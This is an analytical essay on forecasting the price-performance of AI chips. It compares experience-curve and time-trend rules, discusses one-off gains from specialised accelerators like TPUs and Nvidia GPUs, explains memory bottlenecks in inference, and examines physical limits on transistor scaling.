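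If an industry made the same number of chips every year at the same price, but each year's chips were 40 per cent faster for reasons unrelated to how many had been made, the computing power it sold would grow by 40 per cent a year. Over time, the cumulative total would grow at the same rate. A chart would show the cost of a unit of computing power halving with every doubling of output, even though manufacturing experience did not cause the fall.

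The choice of unit makes a large difference in the real data. According to Epoch AI's quarterly estimates, the major designers together sold about 2.25 million accelerators in the third quarter of 2024 and 2.70 million a year later, an increase of 20 per cent. Measured in H100-equivalents, sales rose from 1.36 million to 3.89 million, or 2.9-fold. So most of the growth in computing power in that year came from better chips.

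Chips are an imperfect unit too, because they vary in size. Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators contain two pieces of silicon, each about as large as the single one in an H100. Counting every Blackwell as two chips raises the growth in output from 20 to 59 per cent. The higher figure is probably closer to the growth in what the factories produced, though a better series would measure the silicon area of every model. If the learning rate is 20 per cent and cumulative output grows as fast as sales, costs would fall by about 6 per cent a year on the plain chip count, 14 per cent with each Blackwell counted twice, and 26 per cent or more with output measured in computing power.

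The balance between more chips and better chips also shifts over time. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) found that the performance of the ten most powerful AI systems at each date grew 2.5-fold a year from 2019 to early 2025, with the number of chips and the performance per chip each growing 1.6-fold a year. At Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, the number of chips contributed more to growth. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that shipments rose by about 65 per cent between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000 chips, while their total computing power doubled.

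A forecast based on cumulative output also depends on which chips are counted. Accelerators are made on the same kinds of production line as phone and computer processors, and reducing defects in one product often helps the others. If costs fall with the experience of the whole chip industry, even a very rapid rise in accelerator production adds only modestly to that experience, because the industry's cumulative output was already enormous before the AI boom. Packaging and high-bandwidth memory are more specific to accelerators, so learning may be faster there.

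### How well the rules have predicted costs

Researchers have tested both rules by hindcasting, which means fitting a rule to the data up to some past date and comparing its forecasts with what happened afterward.

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared the forecasts of six rules for 62 technologies, from chemicals and beer to transistors, with 10 to 39 years of data each. Wright's law made the best forecasts, and the time rule came close behind. The difference grew slightly at longer horizons, where it was on the edge of statistical significance. Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between rules.

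One of the other rules makes cost depend on annual output, as it would if the savings came from larger factories and longer production runs. It did only slightly worse at short horizons, so Nagy and colleagues concluded that economies of scale probably matter alongside learning. If AI investment ever drops, the knowledge gained from past production would mostly remain, but the savings from running huge factories at full capacity would disappear as orders fell.

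Wright's law and the time rule did almost equally well because cumulative output had grown roughly exponentially in nearly all the technologies. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) explains that this is common because adding each year's output to a large existing total smooths out the jumps in annual output. In the paper's own hindcasts of 51 technologies, Wright's law did only slightly better than the time rule, and their errors were usually similar in size and direction.

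These tests also favour Wright's law because Lafond and colleagues applied it using the true figures for later output, which a real forecaster doesn't have. Anyone who uses Wright's law to forecast the price of compute in 2035 first has to forecast how many chips the industry will make by then.

The learning rates for transistors and DRAM, the main type of computer memory, are weaker evidence for a high rate for accelerators than they appear. The exponents that Lafond and colleagues estimate imply that cost fell with each doubling of output by 44 per cent for transistors and 38 per cent for DRAM. But transistor output is counted in transistors, and most of its growth came from fitting more of them onto a chip, so the transistor rate involves the same double counting as with H100-equivalents.

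An estimated learning rate may have little to do with learning. In the same dataset, the cost measure for milk fell by 2 per cent a year while cumulative output grew by only 0.7 per cent a year. That implies an 83 per cent fall in cost for each doubling of cumulative output, but dairy farmers have surely not learned faster than chip makers. When both series follow steady trends, w is the rate at which cost falls divided by the rate at which cumulative output grows, so slow output growth makes w large.

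### How forecast errors grow

Neither rule is exact, and a forecaster needs to know how far a given forecast is likely to miss. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked this out for the time rule. They treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

log cost this year = log cost last year − μ + shock

The shocks are random with an average of zero and a standard deviation K. A good or bad year changes the starting point for all later years, so costs don't tend to return to an old trend line. The best forecast starts at the latest observed cost and applies the average past rate of decline. If m yearly changes went into that average, the variance of the forecast error τ years ahead is:

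K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The term τ comes from future shocks. Each year adds an independent shock, so this part of the variance grows in proportion to the horizon. The term τ²/m comes from error in the estimated rate μ. If the estimate is off by one percentage point, the forecast is off by about one point after a year and ten after ten years, so this part grows with the square of the horizon. More past data reduce the variance from estimation error but not the variance from future shocks.

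In the hindcasts, which covered 53 technologies and 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, errors grew with the horizon about as this formula predicts. But the errors were larger overall, because shocks tended to persist, so a year of unusually fast progress was often followed by another. After Farmer and Lafond added a term for this persistence, their model matched the errors well.

The table applies both versions to a technology as volatile as transistors have been (K = 0.24), with ten past yearly changes. It gives the one-standard-deviation range for actual cost, as a factor above or below the forecast. About a third of outcomes would fall outside that range.

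| Years ahead | Independent shocks | Persistent shocks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 2.9 | 4.2 |

The confidence intervals in the studies of GPU prices leave out these future shocks, so they are too narrow to serve as forecast ranges. Farmer and Lafond also found that technologies that improved faster on average had larger shocks. At horizons beyond about 11 years, progress tended to be somewhat slower than predicted, though they had much less data for those horizons.

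Lafond and colleagues derived a similar formula for Wright's law. If output grew at a steady rate in the past and will grow at another steady rate in future, the variance becomes:

K² × (τ + (τ²/m) × (future growth rate ÷ past growth rate)²)

Here K measures the shocks around Wright's law instead of the time rule. If growth continues at its past rate, the formula is the same as for the time rule. If the doubling time drops from two years to nine months, the growth rate rises by a factor of 2.67, and the variance due to estimation error rises by a factor of seven. With the K and m from the table and independent shocks, the likely error at five years rises from a factor of 1.9 to a factor of 3.1. An investment boom is therefore a reason to prefer Wright's law, but it also makes the law's forecasts much less certain.

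### Research spending as a separate cause

Under both rules, improvement requires no separate spending. In the semiconductor industry, however, much of the improvement comes from research into smaller transistors, new manufacturing equipment and better chip designs. Companies can increase their research budgets and their chip production independently of each other.

Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured how much research it took to sustain Moore's law. They estimated the effective number of researchers by dividing chip makers' and equipment suppliers' total research spending by the wage of a highly skilled worker. This number rose about 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or almost 7 per cent a year, while transistor counts kept doubling roughly every two years. The steady trend therefore depended on a growing research effort, because each researcher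 contributed less and less to the rate of improvement.

This finding weakens the case for the time rule, because keeping the rate of progress constant required more and more researchers, not only the passage of time. If the industry had kept the number of researchers it had in 1971, Moore's law would presumably have slowed long ago.

Tom Davidson's 2023 report *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a model of how quickly AI could come to automate the economy, builds on this evidence. Money spent on hardware research adds to a cumulative stock of research, and the stock determines how good chips are:

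FLOP per dollar = constant × (cumulative research input)^r

Davidson's best guess is that each doubling of the research stock brings about five doublings of FLOP per dollar (r ≈ 5). Data from Bloom and colleagues give nearly the same ratio, since transistor counts doubled about five times for each doubling of research effort.

The equation has the form of Wright's law, but with research in place of output, so it can be used to estimate how changes in research spending affect progress. Suppose research spending has grown by 7 per cent a year for a long time. With r = 5, chips improve by about 40 per cent a year. If spending then stays level for ten years, the stock of research grows by the same amount each year, a shrinking percentage of the total, and progress slows to about 22 per cent a year by the end. If spending instead doubles suddenly and then resumes its old growth rate, chips after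 five years are roughly three and a half times as good as they would otherwise have been.

That last result is hard to believe. Doubling the research budget does not immediately double the number of experienced chip designers, and teams working in parallel partly duplicate one another's work. Davidson's model includes a penalty for this duplication and a delay before new designs come into use, and both reduce the effect. The value of r is also uncertain, for the same reason as milk's learning rate. Research and transistor counts both grew steadily for four decades, so r fits the past well whether or not extra research would have produced proportionally more progress. FLOP per dollar also depends on chip design, number formats and what buyers pay, as well as on transistor counts.

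Davidson's model separates spending on hardware research from spending on compute for training AI. Buying a data centre full of existing chips adds to the research stock only indirectly, if chip makers and their suppliers spend part of the proceeds on research or invest in it because they expect future sales. Lafond and colleagues mention a related explanation for Wright's law, in which firms with growing output do more research because they expect to apply the results to more units. If so, some of the apparent learning from production may be the result of research.

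### What the AI boom can and can't show

Investment has accelerated enough for the rules to give different forecasts. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* estimates that capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle has grown by 70 per cent a year since GPT-4 came out in March 2023, reaching nearly half a trillion dollars in 2025. At that rate, it would reach $770 billion in 2026. Company statements and analysts pointed to somewhat slower growth, but according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), spending in June was still on the projected path.

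Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold during 2023, as Nvidia's H100 became available, and about 2.5-fold a year from 2024. Its older estimate of 3.3-fold a year came from fitting one line to the whole period since 2022.

If new computing power grows 2.5-fold a year and capital spending 1.7-fold, each dollar seems to buy 47 per cent more every year, close to Epoch AI's figure of 49 per cent for price-performance. But the match is weak evidence, because capital spending includes buildings, land and equipment unrelated to AI, and the share that goes to accelerators has probably risen. The comparison is cleaner for the leading systems studied by Pilz and colleagues, whose cost figures cover only hardware. Their performance grew 2.5-fold a year and their cost 1.9-fold, so performance per dollar rose about 32 per cent a year.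 That is no faster than the older trends for data-centre chips, despite the investment boom.

A forecaster might still try to estimate a learning rate for accelerators directly. The table compares growth in the cumulative number of Nvidia and Google chips with the change in the market's average price-performance. The chip numbers come from Epoch AI's sales data, which cover these two companies for the longest period, and the price-performance figures come from the quarterly series in the previous section.

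| Period | Growth in cumulative chips | Fall in cost per unit of performance | Implied fall per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2023 to Q3 2024 | 3.2 times | 16% | 10% |
| Q3 2024 to Q3 2025 | 2.0 times | 55% | 55% |

The estimate jumps from 10 to 55 per cent from one year to the next, which makes it useless for forecasting. This is partly because the sales data begin in 2022 and leave out older chips. But adding four million chips to every total, as a rough allowance for the older chips, still leaves a jump from 18 to 67 per cent.

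The timing doesn't fit a simple learning explanation either. Cumulative output grew fastest in the year when price-performance hardly improved, and the large gain came when buyers moved to Blackwell. Because a new accelerator takes years to develop, Nvidia must have started work on Blackwell before most H100s were made. Experience from making H100s may have helped to get Blackwell into production, but it can't explain the main features of the design. Wright's law could still hold if there is a longer delay between output and improvement, but with so few years of data, a forecaster could find a delay that fits almost any theory.

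Output may also rise because costs fall, since companies buy more chips when chips become better value. Lafond and colleagues acknowledge this problem for experience curves in general but leave it out of their model. It seems especially serious for AI, where developers have used each gain in price-performance to train larger models and serve more users. If falling costs do raise output, the fitted learning rate partly measures how strongly buyers respond to prices.

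Finally, the table uses the prices buyers paid, while Wright's law concerns production costs. Nvidia's prices are several times its production costs, so a change in its margin could hide the effect of learning or be mistaken for it. When demand grows faster than factories can increase supply, prices can rise, which would make the learning rate appear negative even if production costs were falling.

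Better evidence would come from a long series of production costs per unit of silicon area, covering years in which output grew quickly and years in which it stalled. Lafond and colleagues show that measuring a learning rate depends on such variation, and that the estimate becomes more precise as the growth of cumulative output fluctuates more. The jump in 2023 was only one large fluctuation, and a single new generation of chips accounts for most of what followed.

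## How do specialised chips lower the cost, and do the gains last?

The jump in price-performance in 2024 and 2025 came with a new generation of chips. Part of their advantage came from specialisation rather than better transistors. Engineers had designed them more closely around the calculations that neural networks need. Specialisation has mattered more since ordinary processors stopped improving quickly. Peake's *AI Chip Architectures* reports that single-task CPU speed grew by 52 per cent a year in the 1980s, but by only 3 per cent a year in 2018.

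Specialisation lowers the cost of a calculation by removing waste. A designer can remove the same waste only once, but anyone who extends a trend line assumes a similar gain every year.

### Where the savings come from

A CPU runs a program as a long series of simple instructions, such as adding two numbers. It has to fetch each instruction from memory and interpret it before carrying it out. Dally, Turakhia and Han (2020), in *Domain-Specific Hardware Accelerators*, estimate that fetching and interpreting an add instruction takes 10 to 4,000 times as much energy as the addition itself. At most about a tenth of the energy therefore goes into arithmetic.

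An accelerator spreads that overhead over many operations. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes Google's first TPU, in which a single instruction multiplies a batch of inputs by a 256 × 256 block of the network's parameters, called weights. For a batch of 200 inputs, that is 200 × 256 × 256, or about 13 million, multiplications and as many additions. The control circuits take up only 2 per cent of the chip's area, far less than in a CPU or GPU.

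The TPU does this work in a grid of 65,536 small multipliers. Each one multiplies two numbers, adds the result to a running sum and passes it on to its neighbour. An input value that the chip reads once takes part in 256 multiplications as it crosses the grid. This saves energy because reading a large on-chip memory takes much more power than the arithmetic. The grid runs at 700 million cycles a second, and each multiplier performs two operations per cycle, which gives the chip's peak speed:

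65,536 × 2 × 700 million ≈ 92 trillion operations per second

Nvidia's tensor cores also multiply whole blocks of numbers at a time, though the blocks are smaller.

Using shorter numbers lowers the cost of a chip's multipliers. Jouppi and colleagues cite estimates that multiplying two 8-bit integers can take a sixth of the energy and silicon needed to multiply two 16-bit floating-point numbers. The whole chip gains less, because halving the length of a number only halves the memory it fills and the time it takes to move.

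Much of the remaining design work goes into moving data. Memory buffers take up 37 per cent of the first TPU, and computation takes up 30 per cent. Newer accelerators also have high-bandwidth memory, stacked beside the chip, for data that doesn't fit on the chip itself. When a model is too big for one accelerator, several share the work and exchange intermediate results at every layer of the network, so fast links between chips keep them from sitting idle.

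Simpler multipliers are smaller and use less power, so more of them fit on a chip and can work in parallel. Dally and colleagues attribute most of the speed-up in accelerators to this kind of parallel work. Their own chip for genetics, Darwin, assembles long stretches of DNA up to 15,000 times as fast as a CPU. But they point out that most applications need changes before they run that much faster, so gains of this size come partly from new algorithms.

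### What Google's first TPU gained

Google's engineers started the TPU project in 2013, after projecting that the company would have to double its data centres if each user did three minutes of voice search a day. They aimed for ten times the cost-performance of a GPU and had the chip in use 15 months later. It could only run trained models (inference), and Google kept buying GPUs to train them.

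Jouppi and colleagues compared the TPU with an Intel CPU and an Nvidia K80 GPU from the same data centres. They used six applications, representing 95 per cent of Google's demand for neural-network inference. The TPU was on average 15 to 30 times as fast as the other two chips, and its performance per watt was 30 to 80 times as high.

The K80 and the TPU came from the same 28-nanometre generation of manufacturing, so comparing them gives good evidence for the effect of design. The TPU's peak speed was 92 trillion operations per second, 33 times the 2.8 trillion of one K80 chip, but the TPU figure is for 8-bit numbers and the K80 figure is for 32-bit ones. If speed rises in proportion as numbers get shorter, the format explains a factor of four and the rest of the design explains a factor of about eight.

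The comparison also favoured the TPU in some ways. Google ran the K80 without its faster "boost" mode, which would have required more power and cooling per server. The applications had strict time limits because users were waiting for the answers, and these limits left the GPU underused. Jouppi and colleagues report speed and power rather than cost, so we can't tell from their results whether Google reached its tenfold target.

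Later TPUs could not repeat this advantage over GPUs, because Nvidia added matrix units and 8-bit arithmetic to its own chips within a few years.

### From the P100 to the GB300

Nvidia's GB300 shows how much design has contributed since the P100. By Epoch AI's measure, it has about 200 times the P100's performance at 5.5 times the price, after inflation. That measure multiplies speed by the number of bits in each number, so the factor of 200 leaves out most of the gain from shorter numbers. The P100's fastest format was 16-bit and the GB300's is 4-bit, so a developer who could use 4-bit numbers throughout would get about 800 times as many operations per second, or roughly 145 times as many per dollar.

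The factor of 200 can be split up using Nvidia's published specifications. The P100 has 15.3 billion transistors on 610 square millimetres of silicon. Its 2017 successor, the V100, has 21.1 billion on 815 square millimetres and was the first with tensor cores. The GB300 has 208 billion on two pieces of silicon that together cover roughly 1,600 square millimetres. The last three rows of the table multiply to give the first.

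| Improvement | P100 to V100 (2016–2017) | V100 to GB300 (2017–2025) | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed × bits | 5.9 times | 34 times | 200 times |
| Silicon area | 1.3 times | 2.0 times | 2.7 times |
| Transistors per square millimetre | 1.0 times | 4.9 times | 5.1 times |
| Speed × bits per transistor | 4.3 times | 3.4 times | 15 times |

The bottom row comes closest to measuring the gains from design, though it also includes faster clock speeds, which come partly from better manufacturing. It shows that performance per transistor rose more in the step to tensor cores than in the next eight years. It has risen 3.4-fold since the V100, but a factor of about 1.5 is available only to developers who use 4-bit numbers, because the GB300's generation has extra circuits for that format. Without that factor, performance per transistor has little more than doubled since 2017.

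Larger silicon area improved price-performance less than it improved speed, because a larger chip costs more to make. The price rose about twice as fast as the area, probably because of costlier manufacturing, much more memory and a higher margin for Nvidia.

Performance per dollar rose 37-fold over nine years. Dividing by the 15-fold gain in performance per transistor leaves a factor of 2.5, or a doubling time of nearly seven years. Performance per dollar would have risen faster than that without specialisation, because Nvidia couldn't have charged as much for a chip without tensor cores. But the calculation suggests that design contributed a lot to the trend.

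### Why memory limits text generation

Peak speed is a reasonable guide to the cost of training, where a chip applies each weight to thousands of tokens at once. Running a language model takes two stages that use the hardware differently. As Peake explains, the model first processes the user's whole prompt in one pass, which resembles training and keeps the arithmetic units busy. It then writes its answer one token at a time. Each token depends on the ones before it, so the chip has to read the model's weights again for every token.

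Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters of 8 bits each, which makes 100 gigabytes of weights. A chip similar to Nvidia's B300 reads about 8 trillion bytes per second from memory and performs 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Each token takes two operations per parameter, so for a single user:

time to read the weights: 100 × 10⁹ ÷ (8 × 10¹²) = 12.5 milliseconds

time for the arithmetic: 2 × 100 × 10⁹ ÷ (4.5 × 10¹⁵) = 0.04 milliseconds

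The user gets at most 80 tokens a second, and the arithmetic units are idle more than 99 per cent of the time. A chip with twice the FLOP/s and the same memory would be no faster.

Operators reduce this waste by serving many users together, so the chip reads each weight once and applies it to every user's next token. In this example, it would take about 280 users to keep the arithmetic units fully occupied. But the chip also stores a record of each user's text so far, the KV cache, and has to read it for every new token. The cache grows with the length of the text, and users can't share it unless their texts begin the same way.

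AI agents make this problem worse because they work through long documents and long histories of their own actions. If each agent needs a 10-gigabyte cache, a chip with 288 gigabytes of memory can hold the model's weights and the caches for only 18 agents. Reading the weights and caches takes 35 milliseconds per step, while the arithmetic takes less than one millisecond.

Google had the same difficulty with its first TPU, long before modern language models. The chip had to do about 1,350 multiply-and-add steps for each byte of weights it read, or its multipliers would run out of data. One of the most common types of application did only 200, which limited it to about 15 per cent of the chip's peak speed. Memory speed limited four of the six applications studied. Jouppi and colleagues estimated that giving the TPU memory as fast as the K80's would have tripled the speed it achieved in practice.

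### Chips for running models, and how to measure them

Designers of inference chips therefore concentrate on memory. *AI推理芯片市场碎片化* (2026), a market survey by the Chinese technology outlet Huxiu (虎嗅网), describes several approaches. Groq, whose technology Nvidia has since acquired, produces tokens using fast memory on the chip itself. Cerebras makes a single processor with 4 trillion transistors from an entire silicon wafer, so data rarely has to leave it. Google has split its eighth TPU generation into one chip for training and another, the TPU 8i, for inference. The TPU 8i has more on-chip memory, a network designed to reduce delays and 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory.

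On-chip memory is fast but expensive, and little of it fits on a chip, so a large model needs many chips. Nvidia plans to combine Groq's chips with its own GPUs, which have enough memory for long texts. Such designs can deliver answers faster without making them cheaper.

FLOP/s doesn't capture most of these changes. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which also accounts for memory and communication between chips. The index models how much of a fixed workload each chip can serve, relative to a GB300. *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) reports that a GB300 has about 25 times an H100's capacity for running agents, but only 2.5 times its 8-bit speed. In Epoch AI's price data, a GB300 costs about 1.6 times as much as an H100, so the gain per dollar is around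 15-fold for running agents and 1.6-fold for work that depends on 8-bit arithmetic.

A good part of the difference comes from the links between chips. Nvidia sells the same silicon in groups of eight and groups of 72, and capacity per chip on the index is about 1.9 times as high in the larger groups. Each chip in a group of 72 stores and reads a smaller share of the weights, which leaves more room for caches.

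The rest probably depends heavily on how much memory is left once the model is loaded. If a model's weights take up 600 gigabytes, eight H100s, with 640 gigabytes of memory in total, have 40 left for users' caches. Eight chips with the GB300's 288 gigabytes each have 2,304 in total, which leaves 1,704. A 3.6-fold increase in memory therefore gives 43 times as much space for users' caches. Doubling the memory again would increase that space only 2.4-fold. Gains as large as 25-fold may therefore come mainly when a new chip first has enough room for the models of its day. They could recur if models outgrow the new chips too, but part of the gain would then only recover efficiency lost as the models grew.

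The index is a model, but measurements support the direction of its results. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* describes a benchmark of coding agents in which Nvidia's GB300 served 57.5 agents at once per chip, while the H200, an H100 with more memory, served 1.4. The GB300 therefore served 41 times as many agents per chip, and 24 times as many for the same electrical power. The results are Nvidia's own, and the ratios would change with the AI model and the response time required.

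Response time alone can greatly change the cost per token. Nexithon Technologies cites tests of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin system by the benchmarking group MLCommons. With 1,536 requests at once, the system produced 48,929 tokens per second, but each user received only 32 of them. With five requests, each user received 161 tokens per second, about five times as many, but total output fell to 804, about one-sixtieth as much.

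Operators can also lower the cost without new chips. WEKA, which sells storage systems, and the cloud company Nebius tested a server with eight B300s on real sessions with coding agents. When they saved the agents' earlier text on shared flash storage, the server produced 3.7 times as many tokens per chip-hour. Without that storage, 60 per cent of the work on prompts went into reprocessing text the system had already processed. Both companies have an interest in the result, but it shows how much the price of a token depends on the rest of the system as well as the accelerator.

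Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the market's total capacity for running agents rose 4.6-fold, while its 8-bit computing power rose 2.6-fold. A forecaster who uses a trend in FLOP per dollar to predict the cost of running AI agents could therefore be badly wrong, even if that trend is accurate for training.

### Which gains can come again?

Designers have already removed most of the overhead of handling instructions. Control takes up only 2 per cent of the first TPU, so removing it would make room for hardly any more multipliers. The move to matrix units is also largely complete, since modern accelerators already use them for nearly all of a neural network's heavy arithmetic.

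Using fewer bits per number can lower the cost a little further. According to Peake, Nvidia introduced fast 16-bit floating-point arithmetic in 2016, 8-bit in 2022 and 4-bit in 2024, though its chips could already multiply 8-bit and 4-bit integers in 2018. Only two more halvings are possible, to 2 bits and then to 1. Developers may not be able to use these formats, because numbers with so few bits can take very few values. A forecaster can reasonably include one more halving, but not one every few years until 2040.

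Memory and links offer the most scope for further gains for now. Nvidia's Rubin Ultra, planned for 2027, will have four pieces of silicon and a terabyte of memory per package, compared with two pieces and 288 gigabytes in the GB300. But the extra silicon and memory cost money, so capacity per dollar will rise by less than capacity per package.

Cotra's 2020 report on AI timelines put the gain from specialisation at a "one-time ~6x improvement". That looks sensible for peak speed, since it lies between the 3.4-fold gain per transistor since the V100 and the 15-fold gain since the P100. It seems too low for running agents, if the 15-fold gain per dollar from the H100 to the GB300 is even roughly right.

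Fuchs and Wentzlaff, in *The Accelerator Wall* (2019), give a more general reason to expect diminishing returns. A specialised design makes good use of a given number of transistors. While that number grows, designers can add multipliers and memory and try arrangements that didn't fit before. When it stops growing, they can only rearrange what they have, and once they have found the best arrangements, each further improvement is smaller.

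A Bitcoin mining chip repeats a single fixed calculation. Its design changed little apart from "a few one-time optimizations", according to *Computer Architecture Today*, the blog of the professional group SIGARCH, so further progress had to come mainly from better transistors. Graphics chips improve by adding more parallel units, which requires more transistors. *Area bloating and the future of specialization* (2026) examines this dependence on transistors over the next eight generations of manufacturing, as transistors shrink more slowly.

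AI is a much less fixed task than Bitcoin mining, which is a good reason to expect further gains from specialised chips, though not to expect a steady rate. In 2016, simple layered networks made up 61 per cent of the load on Google's TPUs, and an older type of network for sequences made up 29 per cent. Developers have since moved to transformers, then to mixture-of-experts models and long-running agents, and each change has given designers something new to optimise. But matrix multiplication has remained central throughout, and that part of the task is nearly as fixed as mining.

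Some chip architects argue that current accelerators still waste much of their silicon. Their modelling suggests that a more specialised chip made on an old 12-nanometre process could outperform the A100 and H100, which use much newer processes. They also estimate that moving from 12 to 3 nanometres would speed up typical AI workloads by at most 2.9 times, while people usually expect an eightfold gain. If they are right, better transistors matter less than Fuchs and Wentzlaff suppose, and better design could still bring a large gain. But designers could make that gain only once, and a real chip would face many software and production problems that a modelled one avoids.

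### How a one-off gain distorts a trend

Suppose that price-performance doubles every 3.5 years for reasons that will continue. Over eight years, specialisation adds a sixfold gain on top, spread evenly. The total improvement is:

2^(8/3.5) × 6 = 4.9 × 6 ≈ 29

A 29-fold improvement in eight years implies a doubling time of 8 ÷ log₂ 29, or about 1.6 years. The underlying trend contributes 22 per cent a year and specialisation 25 per cent, which compound to 52 per cent, close to the 49 per cent a year that Epoch AI measured for 2023 to 2025. The measured rate could therefore include a large temporary gain from specialisation, though the similarity doesn't prove that it does.

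A forecaster who extends the fitted line for another ten years will predict a 68-fold improvement in price-performance. If specialisation yields no further gains, the improvement over those ten years will be sevenfold, and a 68-fold improvement will take about 21 years.

| What happens in the next ten years | Improvement |
|---|---|
| Underlying trend only | 7 times |
| Underlying trend and another twofold gain | 14 times |
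| Underlying trend and another sixfold gain | 43 times |
| Fitted line continues | 68 times |

The forecast would be too high even if the second gain were as large as the first. The second period lasts ten years instead of eight, so designers would need a ninefold gain to match the forecast.

If the sixfold gain arrives evenly, a forecaster can't detect the error from the fit, because all the points lie on a straight line on the logarithmic chart and the statistical interval around the slope is narrow. A longer series reduces the error somewhat. If the same gain falls within 18 years of data, the apparent doubling time is 2.3 years and the ten-year forecast is 20-fold, still nearly three times too high.

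A safer method is to divide the known one-off gains out of the historical series, extend what remains, and then add an explicit estimate for future ones. For a gain of size G during a period of N years, the correction is:

1 ÷ underlying doubling time = 1 ÷ measured doubling time − log₂ G ÷ N

The result depends strongly on G, the one-off gain. If the measured doubling time over eight years is 1.64 years and G is three instead of six, the underlying doubling time is 2.4 years, which gives a 17-fold improvement over the next decade. Forecasters who agree about past prices can therefore still differ by a factor of two or three about the next ten years, depending on how much of the past improvement they think designers can repeat.

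## Could physical limits or new kinds of hardware break the trend?

Removing one-off gains from a trend corrects its slope, but the corrected trend still rises without limit. An engineering forecast instead estimates how good a chip could possibly become and when the industry will reach that limit. Researchers have estimated a limit for speed and another for energy efficiency. A limit for price is harder to estimate, because price depends on manufacturing costs and sellers' margins as well as physics.

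### What limits speed, energy use and price

A chip's peak speed depends on how many arithmetic units it has and how fast each one runs. Clock speeds have stayed between about 1 and 5 billion cycles a second since the mid-2000s, mainly because of heat. Until then, smaller transistors also ran at lower voltages, so a square millimetre of silicon could hold more of them and still give off about the same amount of heat. Voltages then almost stopped falling, because at very low voltages a transistor leaks current even when it is switched off. At room temperature, it takes at least 60 millivolts to reduce the current through a transistor tenfold. Smaller transistors now raise speed mostly by making room for more arithmetic units.

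The energy used in computing depends increasingly on wires. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that a 16-bit operation takes about 0.15 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) and that access to external memory takes about 5 picojoules per bit. Reading one 16-bit number from memory takes as much energy as roughly 500 operations. Shrinking the transistors does little to reduce the energy used by wires, because a centimetre of wire takes about as much charge as it did 15 years ago.

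Manufacturing cost limits how far the price can fall. A new process makes transistors cheaper only if their density rises faster than the cost of a finished wafer. If a process fits 30 per cent more transistors on a wafer that costs 30 per cent more, each transistor costs the same as before.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, found signs that the number of transistors per dollar had already stopped rising. Nvidia's eight-chip A100 server provided 1.9 million GPU transistors per dollar, and its H100 successor provided 1.8 million. Speed per dollar still doubled, because the H100 had a faster clock and did more operations per transistor. These figures use Nvidia's selling prices, so a higher profit margin may explain part of the drop in transistors per dollar.

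Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also cite forecasts by TSMC, which makes the chips, that transistor density would rise by 30 per cent with its 3-nanometre process and a little over 10 per cent with the next, after 88 per cent with the 5-nanometre process. Nvidia has since done better than the 3-nanometre forecast. Its Rubin GPU, made on a 3-nanometre process, has 336 billion transistors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*. That is 1.6 times as many as Blackwell has on the same number of dies, the main pieces of silicon in a GPU. The price of compute depends just as much on what TSMC charges for the newer wafers, and TSMC publishes no price list.

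### A ceiling on speed

Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, published in 2022, is a model of the fastest GPU that ordinary transistors allow. Epoch AI found that two features explained most of the variation in 32-bit speed among 1,948 GPUs. One was the number of cores, the units that do ordinary arithmetic outside the tensor cores. The other was the process size in nanometres:

log₁₀(FLOP/s) = 10.07 + 0.92 × log₁₀(cores) − 0.40 × log₁₀(process size)

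The model extends both trends until they reach a limit. Transistors stop shrinking at between 0.7 nanometres (little more than the width of a silicon atom) and about 3 nanometres. Designers can then add cores only by using fewer transistors per core, which also has a limit. The median dates for the two limits are about 2030 and 2033. The model predicts that speed will level off between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in the 32-bit format.

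Rubin has already reached that range. Nvidia lists it at 130 trillion FLOP/s, or 1.3 × 10¹⁴, at 32-bit precision. The formula predicts about 95 trillion for its 28,672 cores, so it still works fairly well. But Rubin consists of two large dies, while the model assumes that GPUs stay about the same size. The table compares Rubin with the single-die H100, in trillions of FLOP/s without sparsity.

| Number format | H100 | Rubin | Improvement | Improvement per die |
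|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 67 | 130 | 1.9 times | 1.0 times |
| 16-bit (BF16) | 990 | 4,000 | 4.0 times | 2.0 times |
| 8-bit | 1,979 | 17,500 | 8.8 times | 4.4 times |

A die is no faster at 32-bit arithmetic, the format the model uses, than it was in 2022. Nvidia has used the extra transistors for other things, mostly matrix arithmetic with shorter numbers. Rubin has almost 12 million transistors per core, near the top of the range for earlier GPUs used in machine learning, but the last phase of the model requires that number to fall to one or two million. The model could therefore predict 32-bit speed correctly and still be of little use for forecasting the cost of AI.

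The physical limit is also less clear than the model suggests, because the length in a process's name no longer measures its transistors. Ho and colleagues note that transistor gates on a 3-nanometre process are about 48 nanometres apart, and that the industry's 2022 roadmap projected 38 nanometres by 2037, which would raise density only 1.6-fold. Growth in density could therefore slow long before transistors are as small as atoms. But Epoch AI left out chips with several layers of circuits, and these could raise the limit.

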